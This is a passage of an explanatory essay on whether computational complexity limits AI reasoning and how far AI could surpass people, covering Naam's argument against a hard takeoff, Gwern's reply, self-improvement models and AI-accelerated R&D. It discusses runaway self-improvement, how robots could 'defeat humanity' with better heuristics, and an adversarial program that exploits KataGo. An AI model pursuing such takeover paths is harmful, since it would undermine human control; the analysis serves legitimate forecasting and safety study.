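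Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, overcome the limit. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity. That doesn't mean the whole chain is limited in the same way, since every step of an ordinary computer is even simpler, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows how much a transformer can do by combining steps. The second is that models can't write enough tokens, which is right for some tasks. Moving n discs in the Towers of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At five tokens per move, a model limited to 256,000 tokens could write out the solution for 15 discs but not 16. The 14 million tokens that a Claude model wrote while finding the new 3-SAT algorithm, 55 times as many, would be enough for only 21 discs.

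Tools can also get around the limit. A model can write code that prints the moves for any number of discs, and an ordinary computer can run that code. The model can also send a scheduling problem to a SAT solver, or a proof to a proof checker. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may reduce the problem and that several models together can "obviously achieve higher abilities", which is difficult to reconcile with their claim about agents. Tools have worst cases too, so they don't make NP-hard problems tractable. But a model that detects that a task is too long can report this instead of inventing an answer, so even a real limit on computation need not lead to hallucination.

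### Five kinds of limit

These arguments are easier to compare when grouped by the type of limit proposed. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses five categories: computability, complexity, learnability, the capacity of a type of model, and category errors.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives one computability argument. It considers an AI system that never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. Suppose a program asks the system whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops. The system can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system can never say so.

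Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. But they define a human-level system as one that can solve every problem for which a person has a proof, so failing a single contrived problem disqualifies it. A second AI system, built on the assumption that the first is accurate, could give the same proof as the person. The result also does not concern how fast a system runs.

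The table applies Guerzhoy's categories to several arguments.

| Kind of limit | Claim | Example | Proof so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program can do it | Panigrahy and Sharan on trusted systems | Complete, for very strict definitions |
| Complexity | Every program that does it takes too long | Fodor on finding relevant beliefs | Only for the general problem |
| Learnability | A fast program exists, but training can't find it | The Ingenia theorem | Only for arbitrary sources of data |
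| Capacity | This type of model can't represent such a program | Sikka and Sikka on transformers | Only for a single pass |
| Category error | Thinking or understanding isn't computation | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning | None; the claim is philosophical |

Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability, even when their conclusions seem stronger. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. Large enough networks can represent such a model, so the question is whether they can learn it from text. The answer depends on the particular network and data, which researchers can study by experiment but can't yet describe precisely enough for a proof.

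In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour keeps changing, so past data can never provide an adequate model of it. They write that this "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware", so results about running time neither support nor refute it.

Guerzhoy also asks whether sceptics who accept that people are physical systems should assume that P ≠ NP. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures that use language. He argues that if producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks it more reasonable to question P ≠ NP.

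But his own criticism of the Ingenia theorem suggests another possibility. Evolution may have solved an easier case of the problem, producing a mind to fit the Earth rather than an arbitrary environment. The general problem could still be intractable, and P could still differ from NP. Learning from arbitrary data is likewise intractable, although learning to classify photographs is not. Evolution shows that a physical search can produce human-level intelligence, but it took billions of years and did not learn from a collection of text.

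## Do complexity limits cap how far AI could surpass people?

Some writers argue that even if AI came to reason as well as people, complexity limits would keep it from getting far ahead, because a vastly more powerful machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can.

### The argument for a cap

The novelist Ramez Naam made this argument in early 2014, in two guest posts on Charles Stross's blog criticising the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself and becomes vastly more intelligent almost at once. His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to model molecules because the work grows so steeply with the molecule's size, N. The fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², so a trillion times the computing power lets them handle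 a molecule a million times as large. For one of the most accurate standard methods, which takes time proportional to N⁷, the same increase allows a molecule only about 50 times as large.

The table shows how much a machine a million times as fast would gain in general.

| Running time | Largest problem it can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 1,000 times as large |
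| n³ | 100 times as large |
| 1.307ⁿ (the 3-SAT record in August 2026) | 52 more variables |
| 2ⁿ | 20 more variables |

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can push back the boundary "need never fear for lack of work".

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) pointed out that heuristics, the obvious way around complexity limits, can only be so good, as Håstad's result on 3-SAT shows. Walsh was arguing only against runaway growth, and he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

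There is a serious case that computational complexity limits how far AI could surpass people. Planning, design and proof are intractable in general, and people already have decent heuristics for them. Each further improvement may therefore take much more computation than the last, and designing a better AI may be the same sort of problem.

### A successor 70 per cent as intelligent

To illustrate this, Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

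Naam got the figure of 71 per cent by dividing by √2 when he should have multiplied. The AI can handle twice the difficulty that the team could, and twice the difficulty allows √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence. Naam took 1.41 as the successor's intelligence, which is 71 per cent of the AI's own intelligence of 2. But the team, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so the successor should have an intelligence of 1.41 × 2, or 2.83, which is 41 per cent more than its designer's. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that quotes Naam and Myhrvold at length, the writer Gwern adds that an AI could always produce an equally good successor by copying itself.

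The corrected calculation still supports a weaker conclusion. Naam's second post included a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that tracked self-improvement over time. A simple model of this kind gives every generation the same time and hardware.

| Difficulty grows as | Start | 1st AI | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | None |
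| Its power 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.30 | 6.08 | 8 |
| Its square | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Its cube | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.83 |

Every successor is better than its designer, but only the first row runs away.

The limits disappear if hardware improves too. Suppose the hardware doubles with each generation, and that doubling it helps as much as doubling the designer's intelligence. Then even when difficulty grows as the square, the series is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Naam acknowledged that the chart left out how hardware generally improves over time.

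A limit of 4 would also not be very reassuring. Gwern points out that the early arguments about runaway AI required only that intelligence end up well above ours, not that it grow forever. Comparing animals shows that gains can matter a lot even when returns diminish. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at catching mice. A person has 113 times as many as a cat, and people have driven many species to extinction and gone to the Moon.

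Diminishing returns do not always lead to a limit. Walsh gives the example of a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink but whose total grows without limit. The total grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. An AI that improved this way would have no theoretical ceiling but might still appear stuck.

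### What is a unit of intelligence?

All these calculations treat intelligence as a quantity that can double. Baumbart's chart defined it as the ability to do AI research, and an intelligence of 2 as that of whatever an entity with an intelligence of 1 can create. Walsh notes that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The choice of scale affects whether the best machine in the series counts as four times as intelligent as its builders or only slightly more so, but it doesn't remove a ceiling, because the machine is the same whatever number it gets.

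A modestly higher chess rating can be enough to win almost every match. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Komodo's rating is only 17 per cent higher, but the rating formula predicts that it would score about 94 per cent against Carlsen. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Carlsen would win about one in 500 five-game matches.

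*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduces a statistical method that places AI models and tests on a single scale, even when the models have not taken the same tests. Researchers can use the scale to track progress over years, but not to say that one model is twice as intelligent as another, because its zero point is arbitrary.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern reconstructs the argument for a cap from five main premises:

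1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that a single AI would have only small effects. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, then all AIs together would have only small effects too. Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid but considers all five premises questionable or false.

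Hardness proofs usually concern exact answers for every possible input, but real agents can often accept approximate answers. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also specialise in the inputs it meets, or change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows lines painted on the floor. Gwern also lists randomised algorithms, but these probably help less, since most theorists believe randomness never makes an intractable problem tractable.

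Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two reasoners can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously in speed. Good code and specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. As the table of running times showed, a millionfold speedup helps a great deal when running time grows as n², but very little when it grows as 2ⁿ. Naam's argument therefore still holds for problems that really do take exponential time, and an AI would need better heuristics to get far ahead on them.

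Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, explains why P versus NP can't settle whether AI could surpass people. If P differs from NP, the resulting limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers, so it wouldn't distinguish them. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics better than the ones people inherited from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

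Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A shipping company whose profits are a few per cent of its revenue would gain a major advantage from planning routes 1 or 2 per cent more efficiently. Advantages accumulate too, so an investor who earns 8 per cent a year instead of 7 has 59 per cent more money after fifty years. Other tasks have a maximum that no amount of intelligence can raise. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, and Yampolskiy observes that a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve further.

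Finally, AI systems are easy to copy. Training a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years, while copying a trained program takes only another computer. Gwern argues that millions of human-level AIs would transform society even if none of them outperformed a person on any task. This is perhaps the most persuasive reply, because it doesn't depend on how any problem scales. But it applies only to work that can be divided up, and even then the gain can be small. A million copies splitting a brute-force search on one SAT problem could handle only about 20 more variables than a single copy could in the same time.

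### Chess, Go and protein folding

Chess and Go are intractable when the board can be any size. For chess, theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can always find the best move, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Computers overtook the best human players anyway, in chess in the 1990s and in Go in 2016. Gwern finds it awkward that Myhrvold named these games as AI's most impressive successes, since they are hard in the same sense as the mathematics Myhrvold thought would keep people employed. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures.

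People play these games far from perfectly, so a program can beat them all and still be nowhere near the best possible play. Strength against ordinary opponents also doesn't guarantee strength in the worst case. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into a rare kind of position, and human players learned to do the same. Games also have exact rules, unlike much of life, and these rules let a program practise against itself millions of times.

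Naam wrote that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

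AlphaFold 2 succeeded without solving the general NP-hard problem. The proteins in living things have to fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has removed most of the hard cases. The program also learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out over several decades. Its success shows that a theorem about the general problem is a poor guide to the cases people care about, but not that AI could predict the shape of any possible amino acid chain or do as well in a field without such data.

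### Problems that resist any reasoner

Some limits apply to any reasoner, however intelligent. For example, no AI will have a method for determining, for every program, whether it ever stops. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence wouldn't need one, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. That is a good reply to the claim that AI can't surpass people.

Encryption is a practical example. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to go through every 128-bit key. Unless the code has a weakness, a superintelligence couldn't read an encrypted message by thinking harder. But it might get the information another way, since being unable to solve one problem doesn't always prevent reaching the goal behind it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency obtained secrets without breaking the codes, for example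 by tampering with computers in the post, tapping cables or demanding the keys.

Complexity theory is still relevant to what AI could do. In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, one participant claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what AI could do with it. Another replied that a running time of n log n is strong evidence that sorting a list is easy, and that the apparent intractability of simulating quantum mechanics is strong evidence that it is hard. The first participant later withdrew that claim and defended a weaker one. The second also suggested that the time it takes to find an approximate answer for a typical input is a better guide than the worst case.

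### Returns to longer thinking

Trying every possibility brings only logarithmic returns, since each doubling of computing time lets the search handle just one more yes-or-no variable. Language models often show a similar pattern. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model on visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule. The model solved 75.7 per cent of them, and with 172 times as much computation it solved 87.5 per cent, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase.

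Early reasoning models also stopped improving after a certain amount of reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, explains that a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might do no better with a million. He reports that some newer models keep improving well beyond the computation they used per task in training, though perhaps only in some fields. He expects this to be easier in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress, and he expects the gains to shrink the further a model goes beyond its training.

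Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models from one family four simple tasks of varying length, such as adding a list of numbers or checking that brackets match. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the problem. In the addition task, it fell by about two thirds with every 26 additional numbers for the smallest model and every 364 for the largest, which had 47 times as many parameters. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the length increase that produced this drop by about 1.6. Larger models didn't reach correct answers in noticeably fewer tokens.

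The study describes these as diminishing returns, but they are much better than the argument for a cap predicts. The manageable length is multiplied by 1.6, whereas the argument predicts a gain of only one variable. The tasks are also easy for an ordinary computer, so the errors can't be due to intractability. We would expect an exponential decline if the model had a small, constant chance of a slip with each number, about 4 per cent for the smallest model and 0.3 per cent for the largest. A calculator would remove those slips. The models date from early 2025, and the study didn't test them on NP-hard problems.

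Even logarithmic returns can allow steady progress if computation keeps getting cheaper. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a model gains five points from each tenfold increase in computation, gaining 20 points takes 10,000 times as much computation. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, performance that costs 10,000 times too much today would become affordable in under four years.

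### Better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

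Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level with the least computation. An earlier study of training up to 2023 found a yearly reduction of about three times.

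Making computers a million times faster adds 52 variables to the largest 3-SAT problem that the August 2026 record algorithm can handle, whereas the improvement from the 1985 algorithm to that record multiplies the number of variables by 1.8, whatever that number was. If P differs from NP, no better algorithm will make the worst case tractable, but algorithms may still improve a lot.

Much of the measured progress, however, has come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,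 notes that many new methods help far more at large scale. An AI that improved its algorithms without getting more hardware would miss some of those gains, though he thinks the loss is probably small.

AI now contributes to AI research, so Naam's question about successors is partly empirical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up work at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power to test their ideas. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times as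 much labour, human or AI, produces only 3.5 times as much progress unless computing power also grows.

Whether such a process runs away also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Naam's model represents as an exponent. That exponent is still poorly known, and complexity theory doesn't supply it, because "design a better AI" has no agreed input size or test for a correct answer. In a reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), the novelist William Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities.
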